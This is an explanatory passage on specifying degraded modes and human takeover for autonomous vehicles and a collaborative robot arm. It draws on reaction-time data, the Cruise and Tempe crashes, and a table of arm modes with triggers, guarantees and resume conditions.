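According to research summarised in Exponent's report on the Cruise crash, attentive drivers take on average 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. At 20 m/s, a car travels 60 m in 3 seconds and needs another 25 m to stop if it then brakes at 8 m/s².

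These figures are for people who are already driving. Someone who has been reading must also look up, find out what the car is doing and take hold of the wheel, so a realistic T should be longer. The survey from Xspark AI and its partners recommends measuring takeover times under realistic workloads and communication delays. It also says a warning should state the current state and task, the hazard, what the system can no longer do, what the person can do, and how much time is left.

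This assumption failed in a different way in each of the crashes and in the power cut. In Tempe, the operator was looking down. In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again in less than two. During the 2025 power cut, Waymo's staff had too many cars to respond to.

A designer can instead assume an imperfect operator. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* includes such imperfections in the synthesis problem, using a drone that watches a road network as its example. If a car warns its driver once a day and she responds too late 5% of the time, she will respond too late about 18 times a year. The car therefore needs a second fallback for when nobody takes over in time, and the designer must again ask whether there is a safe state.

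A person cannot take over a robot arm nearly fast enough to prevent contact, which took only 0.12 seconds in the earlier example. In the survey, automatic protection handles such hazards, and people make the slower decisions, such as how to recover and whether to resume.

### What to specify for each degraded mode

A degraded mode is a state in which the robot keeps only some of its abilities. For each degraded mode, a designer has to specify what triggers it, what the robot may still do, which guarantee still holds, and when normal work may resume.

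Cruise had a list of five degraded states for its cars. In the mildest, the car had a harmless fault and could finish its shift. In the most serious, it had lost its main driving system and would stop in its lane. For each state, Cruise listed what the car could still do and, for the more serious ones, who would fetch it. But Cruise ranked the states by how well the car could still drive, and took no account of who might be near it. When a Cruise car began to pull over with a woman underneath, it had no fault and was in none of the more serious states.

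For the cell with the arm and the worker, the list might look like this:

| Mode | Trigger | What the arm may do | What remains guaranteed | Normal work resumes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The tray is empty. | Stand at the hand-over point. | The arm hits nobody. The part comes once someone refills the tray. | The tray sensor detects a part. |
| Slow | The worker has reached in twice in one shift. | Deliver parts at up to 0.48 m/s. | A blunt impact on a free hand stays within 0.49 J. Parts still come, but later. | A supervisor has found out why she reaches in. |
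| Halted | A hand is in the path, or the camera fails. | Brake, then hold still. | The arm is at rest within 0.5 s. No part is promised. | The camera works, the path is clear, and she presses both buttons again. |
| Releasing | The arm has halted but still senses pressure. | Back up the way it came at up to 0.1 m/s. | The arm is 5 cm away after half a second, unless something has caught on it. | Somebody has checked her hand and the arm. |

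(The speed in the slow mode is for an arm with the same effective mass as the one Thumm and colleagues used, 4.26 kg.)

According to the survey, designers should name five things for each trigger: the assumption at stake, the signal that shows whether it holds, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person who resolves the problem. For the halted mode, the assumption is that the worker keeps her hands out of the arm's path. The signal could come from a camera that checks the path 25 times a second, and the threshold is any hand in the path. The arm must start braking within 0.1 seconds, and the worker may restart it herself.

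The remaining guarantee also needs careful wording. In the halted mode, the arm can't deliver, so the designer might weaken the delivery requirement to

G (*request* → F (*offered* ∨ *halted*))

which means that every request eventually leads to a part or to a halt. An arm that halts at the first request and never moves again satisfies this formula, although it is lazy in Bloem and colleagues' sense. The designer must add that the arm halts only after one of the listed triggers, and that it resumes once the conditions in the last column hold.

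Automatic restarts need a limit too, or the worker will learn that reaching in delays her by only a few seconds. The survey recommends limiting repeated recovery attempts, and the slow mode does that here, because after the second reach only a supervisor can restore full speed.

Two triggers may also occur together. If the camera fails while the arm is pressing on her hand, the arm should both hold still and back away according to the table. Rashid's rule of choosing the more restrictive action would keep the arm on her hand, so the designer has to state that releasing her hand takes priority. But backing away is wrong if the gripper has caught her sleeve, for the same reason that pulling over was wrong in San Francisco. The arm could open its gripper before it moves, and stop again if the pressure rises.

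The releasing mode also needs power. If the electricity fails while her hand is trapped, the brakes lock and none of the four modes can free her. For that case, the designer has to fit a mechanical release that she can reach with her other hand.
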